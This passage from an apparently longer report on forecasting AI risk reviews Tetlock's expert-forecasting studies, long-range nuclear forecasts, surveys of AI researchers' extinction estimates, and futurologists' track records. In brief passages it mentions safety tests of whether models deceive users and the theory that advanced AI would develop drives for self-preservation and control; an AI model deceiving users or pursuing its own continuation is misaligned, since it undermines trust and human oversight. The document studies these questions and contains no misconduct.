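| Experts with many ideas ("foxes") | 0.015 |
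| Average expert | 0 |
| Random guessing | −0.01 |
| Experts with one big idea ("hedgehogs") | −0.025 |
| Rules that repeat how often things happened recently | −0.025 to −0.045 |

This study, which people often cite to show that simple rules beat experts, found that the result depends on the rule. Assuming that each country would carry on as it had been going produced better forecasts than the average expert's, but assuming that events would happen as often as they had in the recent past did worse than guessing. A base rate from the wrong period or the wrong set of cases can therefore make a forecast worse than a guess, which is a serious worry for AI because it has few good precedents.

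The experts' education, years of experience and access to secret information made no measurable difference to their accuracy, and the more famous ones did slightly worse. How they thought mattered more, and Tetlock used Isaiah Berlin's terms to describe two styles of thinking. Hedgehogs explain most things with one big idea and are often certain. Foxes collect ideas from many places, doubt all of them a little and often say "however". When events surprised them, foxes changed their minds by about 59% of the amount that probability theory required, and hedgehogs by 19%. Foxes also forecast better inside their own speciality than outside it, but hedgehogs forecast worse inside theirs, presumably because knowing more about a subject gave them more ways to defend their big idea.

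Some hedgehogs complained that the questions were too short-range, arguing that the long-term direction of the world was clear even if particular events might be hard to predict. But as Collins points out, the hedgehogs disagreed about what that direction was, so at most a few of them could be right. The same problem arises with AI, where some people are certain that superintelligence will kill everyone and others are certain that it is a fantasy.

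Foxes were especially prone to overestimating the probability of detailed scenarios. Tetlock asked some experts whether Canada would break up, then had them work through scenarios involving elections, referendums and recessions. Each expert's probabilities should have added up to 1, but the totals averaged 1.58 overall and 2.09 among foxes, because each story seemed plausible while they were considering it. Even after the foxes scaled their probabilities to add up to 1, their forecasts were no better than the hedgehogs'. Much of the debate about AI risk consists of detailed scenarios, so open-minded readers should be careful not to overestimate how likely they are.

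Tetlock's study may have been unfair to experts. In Collins's account, the economist Bryan Caplan objected that Tetlock asked hard questions and offered only sensible answers, which helped the random guesser. The guesser could not lose points by choosing an absurd answer, such as the economy growing by a million per cent. Easier questions would have shown more clearly that experts know things, but that doesn't help someone who needs a forecast on a hard question. Bueno de Mesquita (2010), a political scientist who builds forecasting models, was not surprised by the results. He thinks that expertise consists of knowing an unusual number of facts, and that this differs from having a reliable way to turn them into predictions.

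### Twenty-five years ahead

Kahneman and Klein concluded from Tetlock's results that long-term political forecasting is impossible. They argued that the twentieth century would have gone very differently, in ways nobody could predict, if the three fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female.

But Tetlock's main questions looked only one to five years ahead, and evidence about longer periods is scarce. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* notes that most arguments on the subject just list predictions that look clever or foolish in hindsight, and that a proper experiment would take at least ten years. Tetlock had started a small one alongside his main questions. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of forecasts he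 collected in 1988 and 1997 and could finish scoring only in 2022.

In 1988 he asked 13 people, and in 1997 another 34, how likely various countries were, within 5, 10 and 25 years, to test a nuclear weapon and openly declare that they had one. In 1997 he also asked 40 questions about whether particular borders would change or regions secede. People counted as specialists in 1997 if they had written on the topic. The others were highly educated generalists.

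Specialists on nuclear weapons did clearly better than generalists. Their average Brier score was 0.034 against 0.057, and they also beat a rule that was given the actual frequency of such events in advance. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), a reply by Tetlock and his co-authors to their commentators, lists the average 25-year forecasts by country. Specialists gave Pakistan 71%, North Korea 72% and India 75%, and all three later tested weapons. Generalists gave them between 51% and 54%. Specialists also gave lower chances to most of the countries that never built a bomb, though both groups were wrong about Iran, which specialists put at 52%.

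Specialists and generalists both overestimated how far nuclear weapons would spread, but specialists did so less. When specialists put the chance of proliferation above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for generalists. Tetlock and his colleagues had suspected that specialists would exaggerate the danger because it makes their field look important. People who study a danger for a living may be biased about it, as critics often say of AI safety researchers, but in this case they raised fewer false alarms than generalists.

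On questions about borders and secession, the specialists had no advantage over the generalists. The specialists scored 0.097 and the generalists 0.092, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Accuracy also fell faster as the forecasts extended further into the future.

Daniel Treisman, in a commentary that Tetlock and colleagues answer, argues that nuclear weapons were different because specialists help most when causes are moderately regular. If causes are very regular, everyone can see what will happen, and if they are too irregular, nobody can. A country needs certain materials, skills and motives to build a bomb, and specialists know what these are. Borders, however, move for many local reasons, and few people can be experts on both Sri Lanka and Quebec. Poast (2023), in *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes*, suggests that nuclear weapons are also technical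 enough to put an ordinary well-informed person at a disadvantage.

This result challenges Kahneman and Klein's view, because the specialists did what the two had called impossible. The specialists had seen very few countries acquire the bomb, so they can't have learned their skill from frequent feedback. They also had only about a minute per country, which left little time for careful analysis. Understanding how something works can apparently make up for a lack of practice at predicting it, if it works in a fairly regular way.

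The study was small, however, and only three countries acquired nuclear weapons. Tetlock and colleagues admit that they chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a better chance of being right, and the period turned out to be fairly calm. The study is good evidence that specialists can sometimes forecast accurately 25 years ahead, but weak evidence of how often they can do so.

### A war that didn't happen

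In 1997 Tetlock also asked how likely it was that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. This resembles the question of AI catastrophe much more closely, since it concerns a disaster that might happen only once. Specialists gave an average of 5% for the next ten years and 11% for the next 25, while generalists gave 13% and 18%. No such attack happened, so the specialists scored better.

If a disaster had occurred in the first ten years, the specialists would have scored worse than the generalists (0.85 against 0.73), and people would now be calling nuclear experts complacent. Tetlock and colleagues conclude that when specialists are less worried about a danger than other people are, a single disaster will reverse the ranking of the two groups. They add that nobody knows whether the true risk was negligible or as high as 5% a year.

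Their formula for adding up risk over time makes it clear how little a quiet period proves. If the chance of a disaster is *f* each year, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one disaster in *T* years is

$$P=1-(1-f)^T$$

At 5% a year, the chance of a nuclear attack within 25 years would be about 72%, leaving a 28% chance of avoiding one. Even an annual risk of 1% becomes a 63% risk over a century. Most of the forecasters raised their estimates too little for longer periods, though the nuclear specialists came closest to compounding the risk correctly. Someone who gives AI a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2035 and a 6% chance by 2100 may be making the same mistake, unless they think the danger will largely pass after 2035.

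The choice of scoring rule also matters. Suppose one forecaster gives a disaster a 1% chance, another gives it 10%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are 0.98 and 0.81, both terrible and not very far apart. Tetlock and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score instead, which is the negative logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. The first forecaster gets 4.6 and the second 2.3. Forecasters who expect this scoring have more reason to think hard before they dismiss a disaster, but it still can't show who was right while nothing happens. The specialists and generalists gave nearly the same chance of nuclear use, about 30% over the next 50 years and 40% over the next 100, so knowing which group had the better record didn't help with the longest-range question.

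### How a layperson can choose

Few people who want to know about AI risk can look up an expert's Brier score. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman suggested five kinds of evidence that laypeople can use when experts disagree: the experts' arguments with each other, the number of other experts who agree with each side, the opinions of people qualified to judge the experts (as reflected in credentials, for example), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

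Goldman saw problems with most of the ways a layperson can judge experts. A layperson may not understand the arguments and end up preferring whoever answers objections most smoothly. Agreement among many experts helps only if they reached their opinions at least partly independently. If one researcher's warning doubles the odds that the risk is high, an independent warning from a second researcher doubles them again. If the second researcher repeats whatever the first says, that warning adds nothing. Credentials are only as reliable as the process that awards them. In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler note that some researchers identify experts by reputation, but their own definition also requires performance that is repeatable and better than other people's.

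Goldman thought that track records might be the best evidence of expertise. A layperson can't follow an astronomer's calculation of the next eclipse, but can see whether it happens when predicted. After enough correct predictions, it makes sense to trust the astronomer on matters that no layperson can check. Forecasts about AI can build trust in the same way, but only if their outcomes are already known.

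A good record in one field can also make people overconfident in another. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne calls passing judgement outside one's own field "epistemic trespassing". His 2019 paper of that name opens with Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel prizes and then insisted, against the medical evidence, that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Trespassers may lack the other field's facts, its skills or both, and may not know enough to notice. But Ballantyne points out that many questions belong to several fields. AI risk is one of them, so nobody can answer the whole question without trespassing. He recommends more modesty and more collaboration, which is sensible but doesn't settle whose estimate to use in the meantime.

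In an online forum, one participant argued that superforecasters' opinions on AI risk should hardly change anyone's mind. The participant thought people deserve deference if they have a good record in exactly the domain in question, or if their field selects strongly for being right, as mathematics does because others can check the proofs. People might also earn it by repeatedly making arguments that hold up, or by being both honest and much cleverer than you. The participant thought superforecasters met none of these criteria. They had underestimated AI's progress on standard tests, and those the participant had talked to knew little about AI. They tended to argue that new technologies rarely cause extinction, but the participant thought the arrival of a cleverer species was a better comparison.

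A former employee of a forecasting platform agreed, having asked many forecasters about AI risk and found that they barely knew the arguments and had little interest in them. Another participant pointed out that chess experts are obviously better than superforecasters at predicting the best move, while superforecasters are good at geopolitics. It was unclear whether long-range AI forecasting is closer to chess or to geopolitics.

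The main reply was that AI risk depends on regulation and how quickly people adopt the technology, as well as on what it can do, that nobody has a proven record in all three areas, and that a "domain expert" is often just someone with strong opinions about a complicated subject. The replier agreed that people who had predicted AI progress better should gain some credibility, but asked how much success at predicting test scores should count towards claims about human extinction. The replier also thought it partly circular to dismiss superforecasters for choosing the wrong comparison, since the two sides disagreed about whether the comparison was wrong.

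Like the argument against listening to AI builders, the demand for a track record in exactly the right domain would rule out everyone if people applied it strictly. That demand works better on narrower questions, where some people do have track records. The complaint that superforecasters haven't studied the arguments is stronger, because anyone can check it by asking them, but it applies equally to AI researchers who have never looked into AI safety. The replier also warned that when people find no clear experts, they tend to conclude that they should trust their own opinion, although the lack of experts doesn't make that opinion more accurate.

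### What feedback each group gets

No group has had feedback on an AI catastrophe, but each gets feedback on something related.

Superforecasters have the best general forecasting record. They usually learn the results of their forecasts within months or a few years. But very few of their questions ended in an unprecedented disaster, so a forecaster who always gave disasters a tiny probability would have done well on them.

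Futurologists usually get the least feedback. Many of their predictions can't be checked for decades, and many have no date or probability, so it can be hard to tell whether they came true. They also work with the kind of scenarios that misled Tetlock's foxes.

Economists can check their forecasts against official statistics every few months, while security analysts often learn late or never whether a judgement was right. Intelligence analysts were among Shanteau's poor performers, which is a reason to be cautious about Cowen's preference for national security specialists. The nuclear specialists did much better, perhaps because their subject was narrower and more technical. Security and weapons specialists may have a similar advantage in judging whether an attacker could use AI to make a particular weapon.

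AI safety researchers can test whether a model deceives its users when given the opportunity. These tests give quick, clear feedback about present models, but they can't confirm that a far more capable model would behave the same way. Researchers' warnings can also make their forecasting record look worse. If a company fixes a fault because a researcher predicted it would cause an accident, the accident doesn't happen and the prediction looks wrong.

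Other AI researchers, especially developers, get the fastest feedback. They may know within days whether a new method works, and they repeatedly see the same kinds of success and failure. By Kahneman and Klein's conditions, their judgement of what the next system will be able to do should be good evidence. They have had far less practice forecasting ten or twenty years ahead, and as Selman admitted, the field failed to predict the success of deep learning. They also get almost no feedback on how governments, armies and criminals will respond to what they build. Researchers who are usually right about short-term results can easily feel just as sure of their long-term forecasts.

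## What do AI researchers say about the risk, and what can surveys of them show?

Most AI researchers sound unsure when asked about the long-term future. The standard source for their views is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025) by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. In October 2023 the team, led by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts, surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. It asked them about high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. About two thirds of respondents (68%) thought its long-run effects were more likely to be good than bad. But nearly half of these optimists also gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad effects, such as human extinction, and most of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good ones.

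These opinions date from 2023, before AI began to solve famous open problems in mathematics. Grace ran the survey again in 2024 and wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025 that the results were coming soon. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026), which put the same question to 241 language models, still used the 2023 answers to represent human experts.

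### What the 5% means

Everyone in the 2023 survey had to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist one day and divide 100% among five possible effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. Later, each person got one of three randomly assigned questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| What respondents gave a probability for | Number who answered | Median | Gave at least 10% |
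|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run effects, assuming high-level machine intelligence exists | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 51% |

Newspapers usually report the median, the answer of the person in the middle. The mean is much higher. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 16.2% for the second question in the table. The two differ because most answers were low and some were very high. If five researchers say 1%, 2%, 5%, 12% and 60%, the median is 5% and the mean is 16%. Changing the last answer to 90% would raise the mean to 22% without changing the median. So the median describes a typical researcher, while the mean also reflects how worried the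 most worried researchers are.

The median can also stay the same when opinions change. Between 2022 and 2023, the share of respondents who gave extremely bad effects at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%, but the median stayed at 5%, the same as in 2016. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can stay at 5% if many of them give that answer, even as the answers above and below it change. But the median was 2% in 2019, when other researchers put the same question to authors from two of the same conferences.

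The 5% also covers outcomes other than extinction. Grace concedes in the FAQ that nobody can tell how much of it respondents meant for the death of every human and how much for some other permanent loss of control. A few wrote in comments that they had other disasters in mind. Comparisons with other surveys are even harder, because "catastrophe" can mean something far milder. The 272 specialists in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nothing changed, but a financial loss of over $100 billion counted as catastrophic.

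Individual researchers' estimates still make news. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at DeepMind, put the chance that AI leads to extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher gave a similar figure in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Such estimates were already common three years earlier, when between 38% and 51% of the researchers in Grace's survey gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome about as bad.

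### Who answered

Grace and colleagues collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at any of five conferences or in one journal, and found working email addresses for 18,459 of them. Of these, 15% took part, which is normal for a survey of this size. About 58% of those who answered gave extremely bad effects at least a 5% chance, which is fewer than one in eleven of the people invited. Most of those invited did not respond, so the result represents the field only if they think roughly like those who did.

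People who were worried about AI may have been more likely to reply. Self-selected groups can be very unrepresentative. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the average answer to an adapted version of the extinction question, asked before the talks began, was 50.5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes much of the gap between the audience's answers and the AI researchers' answers to who chose to attend, though the question's wording and the date also differed.

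As precautions, Grace's team described the topic in the invitation only as the future of AI progress, without mentioning risk, and offered $50 for a survey that took most people about 16 minutes. A trial had shown that payment raised the response rate. Only 15% of those who opened the survey looked at the first questions and left without answering any, and 95% of those who began answering reached the end. Even if everyone who stopped partway had been among the least worried, the median estimate would still have been 5%.

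The team also looked up public information about 369 people who had responded and 589 who had not. Women, people in industry and people with at least 1,000 citations were each about a third less likely than others to respond. The shortage of people from industry matters most here, because developers see new systems first. But industry and university respondents gave the same median, 5%, and well-cited researchers answered much like everyone else. People in Asia were also somewhat less likely to respond, and respondents who had studied there gave a higher median, 10%, so correcting for the lower response rate in Asia would make the field look slightly more worried.

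Political motives for declining the survey are harder to measure. Some researchers dislike the survey because AI Impacts has received money from funders linked to effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a major threat to humanity. In 2024 the team let people who declined the survey say why. Only 12 did, and two of them wanted to avoid encouraging such research. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* raises the possibility that surveys like this attract researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. They might expect powerful AI sooner, but it is unclear whether they would expect more harm from it.

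Grace's best evidence against a large bias comes from people who had thought little about the subject. The survey asked how much thought respondents had given to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and only 10% chose the top answer, that it was a particular interest of theirs. Those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little" gave a median of 5% for extinction or similar disempowerment, the same as the whole group. People with so little interest in the topic can't have joined the survey to warn about the risk.

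Although this makes the survey more representative, the number is less impressive because the typical answer would have been the same without the respondents who had thought hard about the question.

### One event, two dates

The researchers' forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive show how loosely they hold their opinions. Grace's team asked most respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047. The team asked others the same question about occupations instead of tasks, and that forecast reached 50% only in 2116.

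The two events are nearly the same. A surgeon's job consists of tasks, so a machine that beats people at every task should be able to replace the surgeon. Yet the date for all occupations was almost 70 years later than the date for all tasks, and the gap was over 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys too. The questions differed in two other ways, but neither seems enough to explain such a large gap. Before giving a date for all occupations, people had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job that machines would be among the last to master. Thinking about such a hard case may have made them more cautious. Also, only the question about tasks told them to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

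In a more controlled test, the team asked about the same event in two ways. A random half of respondents estimated how many years it would take for the event to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% probability. The other half estimated the probability that it would happen within set periods, such as 10 or 20 years. For machines that could do every task, the first group put a 50% chance at 17 years, while the second put it at 34.

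The two forms of the question were assigned at random, so the two halves should have held much the same opinions. The wording alone doubled the predicted wait. An astronomer would give the same date for the next eclipse however you phrased the question, because the date is calculated. Most AI researchers evidently have no such calculation. They have a vague sense that the machines are neither imminent nor centuries away, and the number they give depends partly on how the question is worded.

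The survey is better evidence of how opinions changed, because Grace's team used almost the same wording each time. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast for all tasks moved from 2060 to 2047, and the forecast for all occupations from 2164 to 2116. Even the half of respondents whose version of the question produced later dates expected a shorter wait in 2023 than the whole group had in 2022. So researchers had come to expect powerful AI sooner, even though their answers don't show exactly when they expected it. Oddly, their average estimate of the chance of extremely bad effects fell over the same period.

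Wording affected the risk estimates too, though less. In the table above, respondents asked about a failure to control AI gave higher probabilities than those asked about AI advances in general. They should not have been higher, since a failure to control AI is only one of the ways AI advances could destroy humanity. The gap in the last column is only four percentage points, and chance could account for it, but the medians were also 5% and 10% in 2022. Naming a specific way AI could go wrong may have made disaster easier to imagine, as it did for Tetlock's foxes when they worked through scenarios about Canada. Medians can also exaggerate a difference. Here, the four-point gap was enough to move the middle respondent from one popular round number to the next, doubling the median.

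The question format also affected the answers. Respondents gave extremely bad effects a mean probability of 9% when they had to divide 100% among five outcomes, but gave extinction or similar disempowerment a mean of 16.2% when they considered it alone. People asked only about extinction may not consider how much probability their answer leaves for other outcomes.

Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 study that found a much larger effect among the general public. It asked college graduates to estimate the existential risk from AI. Some of them first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in percentages. If the way a question is asked affects AI researchers as much, their 5% estimate might be almost useless as evidence.

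AI Impacts gives some reasons to doubt that respondents meant much smaller probabilities than they wrote. Someone who means one in a million but feels they must write a whole number would put 0% or 1%. Many respondents wrote 10%, 20% or more, and it is unlikely that they all meant a tiny fraction. People who had thought a lot about the issue, and so had probably come across other small probabilities, gave a median of 9%. These are fair points, but trying the lightning example on AI researchers would be a better way to settle the question, and nobody seems to have done it.

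### What worries them most

A team at University College London thinks asking for probabilities is a mistake. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) invited almost 100,000 people who had written AI papers to take a survey in June and July 2024, and analysed 4,260 responses. One question was open: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted the 3,718 answers into about fifty categories. The most common were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Only 3.4% of answers fell under existential risk.

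That figure is correct, but it depends on how the team drew the categories. "Alignment and control", the worry that AI won't follow human values or stay under human control, was a separate category with 4.0%. Advanced AI had another 2.0%, and the disempowerment of humans had 1.0%, although Grace's extinction questions explicitly included disempowerment. Adding these three to that figure gives about 10%, or slightly less if some answers fell under two headings, which would be roughly level with malicious use. But some people who wrote about alignment were probably thinking of today's systems making bad decisions, and they shouldn't be counted among those who fear extinction.

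Even 10% is a small minority, but that is compatible with the median researcher giving extinction or something like it a 5% chance, because the two teams asked different questions. If homeowners are asked what worries them most about their house, they will probably mention the mortgage or the damp. Many would also put the chance of a serious fire in the next thirty years at a few per cent, and they pay for fire insurance. Similarly, someone can think extinction has a 5% chance and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening.

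Grace's respondents had the same priorities when her team asked how much concern each of eleven possible harms deserved over the next thirty years. False information came first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. Catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with the wrong goals came seventh. So the two surveys mostly agree about what researchers worry about, but their reports emphasize different findings. The London team presents its figure for existential risk as a corrective to AI safety's focus on long-term, speculative risks, but the figure isn't strong enough evidence for that, because respondents had to name a single worry and couldn't mention a second.

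O'Donovan and colleagues object more broadly to Grace's approach. They argue that asking researchers for a probability treats them as if they had privileged access to the future, and hides how uncertain and divided they are. They also complain that the survey leaves no room for respondents to describe the risks in their own terms. Sociologists have found that the people closest to a technology tend to be less certain about it than those one step removed, and O'Donovan and colleagues think that asking for numbers conceals this.

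Their second complaint is stronger than their first. Grace's survey shows disagreement quite well because it reports the whole spread of answers, and an open question about worries doesn't measure uncertainty. But a question about extinction does prompt people to think about extinction. Someone who has never considered it will still give an answer, and that answer will look the same as a considered view. An unprompted answer at least shows that the person had the worry before taking the survey.

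The London survey also had weaknesses. Its authors offered no payment and reported a response rate of 7.6%, but Grace gets 4% by counting only the responses in the final analysis. The authors advise against reading too much into their results and expect that people who like answering such questions were more likely to reply.

Yes-or-no questions produce a third kind of result. In 2022 another team asked computational linguists, who study how computers handle language, whether it was plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. About 36% agreed. People can therefore quote accurate survey results to portray AI researchers as either calm or frightened, because the researchers were asked different questions.

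Questions about policy have the same problem. In 2023 Grace's team asked what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower pace, 27% the current one and 39% a faster one. In the more recent survey that Sandle reported in November 2026, over half favoured slowing or stopping the development of leading systems. The two surveys asked different questions, so comparing their figures can't show how far opinion has moved, though researchers may well have become more cautious.

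### Do they know the arguments?

Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, mainly to find out whether they had heard the case for worrying. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors from one of the conferences that Grace's team used, and about 10% replied. Two thirds of the respondents worked at universities. Roughly ten were AI safety researchers, most of whom Field reached through the fellowship programme that funded the survey.

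The best-known result is that 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, though it is easy to agree with that without being alarmed. In the same survey, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, and 42% agreed that AI able to outdo the best human scientists is too far away to be worth worrying about. Since 78% and 43% add up to 121%, at least a fifth of the respondents must have agreed both that researchers should be concerned and that the risks are overstated. These answers are compatible, because respondents may think the danger is real but smaller than newspapers suggest.

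Field also asked how well people knew certain ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the theory that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as keeping themselves running, because those means help with almost any goal. Field reports in the summary that only 21% had heard of it, but in the detailed results, 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name. Either way, most of these experts didn't know one of the central arguments for expecting advanced AI to be dangerous.

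People who knew these ideas tended to be more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight (supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Familiarity with instrumental convergence was more weakly linked to worry. Its correlation with the view that risks are overstated was −0.23, so it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that view.

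Field suggests that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research. It could, but knowledge and worry would also go together if worried researchers were more likely to read the research and reading it changed nobody's mind. Suppose that 30 out of 100 researchers are worried before they read anything. Half of them then read about AI safety, as do a tenth of the other 70, and nobody's mind changes. Of the 22 readers, 15 are worried, or 68%. Of the 78 who haven't read anything, 15 are worried, or 19%.

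A person's job could also lead to both knowledge of the terms and concern about AI. AI safety researchers learn the vocabulary at work, and most of them would not have taken the job without some concern. Field deliberately recruited safety researchers, which strengthens the link in the sample. People can also accept an idea without knowing the term for it. About half of respondents agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control, so some of them must have accepted the main point of instrumental convergence without recognising its name.

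The most worried respondents were slightly less familiar with standard machine-learning concepts, so a sceptic could also say that they worry because they don't understand how the systems work. The evidence for that claim is about as strong as the evidence that sceptics are less worried because they haven't read the relevant work.

An experiment can give better evidence, and Field's survey included one. Each participant read one of four short passages, assigned at random. Three warned about advanced technology, including one by Stuart Russell, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI misuse. People became slightly more concerned afterwards, but the changes were too small to rule out chance. This suggests that the arguments don't persuade people easily, but the evidence is weak because the passages took less than five minutes to read and only 87 people, about 22 per passage, reached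 the last part of the survey.

In Grace's survey, researchers who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median probability of 9% to extinction or similar disempowerment, against 5% for those who had thought little. This difference is also hard to interpret. Grace and colleagues say that thinking about a topic presumably improves people's predictions, but that people may also think about it because they are already concerned. A better test would follow the same researchers for several years and record their beliefs before and after they studied the arguments.

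### Guesses and analyses

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, declined an invitation to take Grace's survey after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Dietterich complained that many of them were written from the perspective of people who already expected doom. Some required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would one day exist, which not every researcher accepts. Dietterich also doubted that most respondents were "performing a careful risk analysis", and pointed out that nobody asked them to support their predictions. Dietterich thought it would be better to pay for research that assessed each risk properly.

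The complaint about assumptions applies to the question on long-run effects. But the three questions about extinction included no such assumption, and respondents' estimates were, if anything, higher. Another critic, Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam, took the survey and regretted it. He objected that the questions never explained how AI would cause extinction. His criticism is reasonable, although the one question that specified a cause, a failure to control AI, got the highest estimates.

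Dietterich's point about careful analysis is harder to answer. Respondents spent about 15 minutes on the whole survey, and most were not particularly interested in the subject. Grace answers the charge of bias partly by pointing out how little many of them had thought about it, but that also supports Dietterich's objection.

Still, quick answers aren't always bad. Tetlock's nuclear specialists needed only about a minute per country because they had already spent years studying the subject. An AI researcher who designs image-recognition systems can draw on years of experience when asked what such systems will do next, but may have no experience relevant to whether AI will escape human control.

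Grace's team claims little more than this. In their paper, they warn that the respondents "are experts in AI research, not AI forecasting", and take the effects of wording as evidence that even the combined answers may be inaccurate. But they still count AI researchers among the people best able to make an educated guess. In the FAQ, AI Impacts accepts that the answers are rough, and says that more thorough study of the problems they point to would often be better than acting on the exact figures. Dietterich wants the same kind of study. He and AI Impacts disagree mainly about whether guesses are worth collecting in the meantime.

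Grace gives two reasons for doing so. The first is that governments must act on some guess about the future, whether they regulate AI or leave it alone, and the guesses of thousands of fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge. Whether this holds for AI researchers depends on how they compare with other forecasters, which a survey of researchers can't show.

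The second reason holds even if the numbers are poor. People used to say that nobody who worked in AI was worried about existential risk, which would have been reassuring if true. Etzioni made a similar claim in MIT Technology Review in 2016. But in the first round of Grace's survey, that same year, the median researcher put the chance of extremely bad effects at 5%.

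## How well have futurologists predicted technology?

Futurologists seem a natural alternative to AI researchers because they specialize in predicting the future. Some of their predictions are old enough to check, and several people have counted how many came true, with widely varying results. For Ray Kurzweil, the best-known futurist to write about AI, estimates of the share that came true range from 7% to 86%.

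### Horoscopes and hits

Many predictions are too vague to score. Dan Luu, a programmer, reviewed the people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found several whose books contained almost nothing he could score. In *Megatrends*, John Naisbitt announced a move from an industrial society to an information society, which sounds right but is not specific enough to be proved wrong. The physicist Michio Kaku often wrote that something "may" happen, which is true whether or not it does. Other predictions have no date, or one too distant to check. Gerard O'Neill wrote a book in 1980 about life in 2081, though he also made a checkable prediction that there would be many space colonies by about 2010.

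People also remember hits better than misses. A futurist who makes 500 predictions and gets 4% of them right has 20 successes to advertise, as Luu points out, and hardly anyone will look up the other 480. Admirers sometimes credit futurists with hits they didn't make. For example, some say the designer Buckminster Fuller foresaw Bitcoin, because he expected an energy-based system of accounting for wealth, and creating bitcoins uses energy. In the same interview, Fuller predicted that we would send people by radio, because atoms and radio waves both have frequencies.

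Hindsight can hide successes too. Gavin Leech, whose consultancy Arb Research scored hundreds of mid-century predictions, often smirked at a claim before realising it had come true under another name. It is also hard to recognise the imagination behind a prediction once the technology has become ordinary.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks avoided most of these problems. On 1 January 2018 he published predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, with dates up to 2050. A year later he graded them in *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01* (Brooks 2019), the first of a planned series of annual reviews. Brooks grades his own predictions, but anyone can check his grades against the original wording, which is harder to do for most earlier futurists.

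### Three science-fiction writers

*The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), by Holden Karnofsky, reports how well Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein predicted the future. Tyler Cowen had asked how well past thinkers did at this, leaving out those who are famous because they got something right. So Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked Arb Research to look at these three writers, whose fame rests on their stories and not on good predictions. Karnofsky had a reason to hope that long-range prediction works, because he argues that AI could make this the most important century for humanity.

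Arb collected 475 files, about a third of the three men's non-fiction, and ignored their fiction. It marked every technology prediction it found as right, wrong or ambiguous, and rated its difficulty from 1, for something generally known, to 5, for a prescient claim with no trend to support it. Most predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually assigned them the average time span of the same author's dated predictions. Karnofsky then counted the predictions with a time span of at least 30 years. The table leaves out the ambiguous cases, and its third column is the first minus the second.

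| Author | All correct | What technology could do | How it would interact with the economy or culture | Difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 of 52 (44%) | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) | 10 of 21 (48%) |
| Clarke | 129 of 277 (47%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) | 14 of 24 (58%) |
| Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32%) | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) | 1 of 17 (6%) |

All three writers predicted machines more accurately than how society would use them. Critics of AI researchers would expect this gap, although some of the numbers are small.

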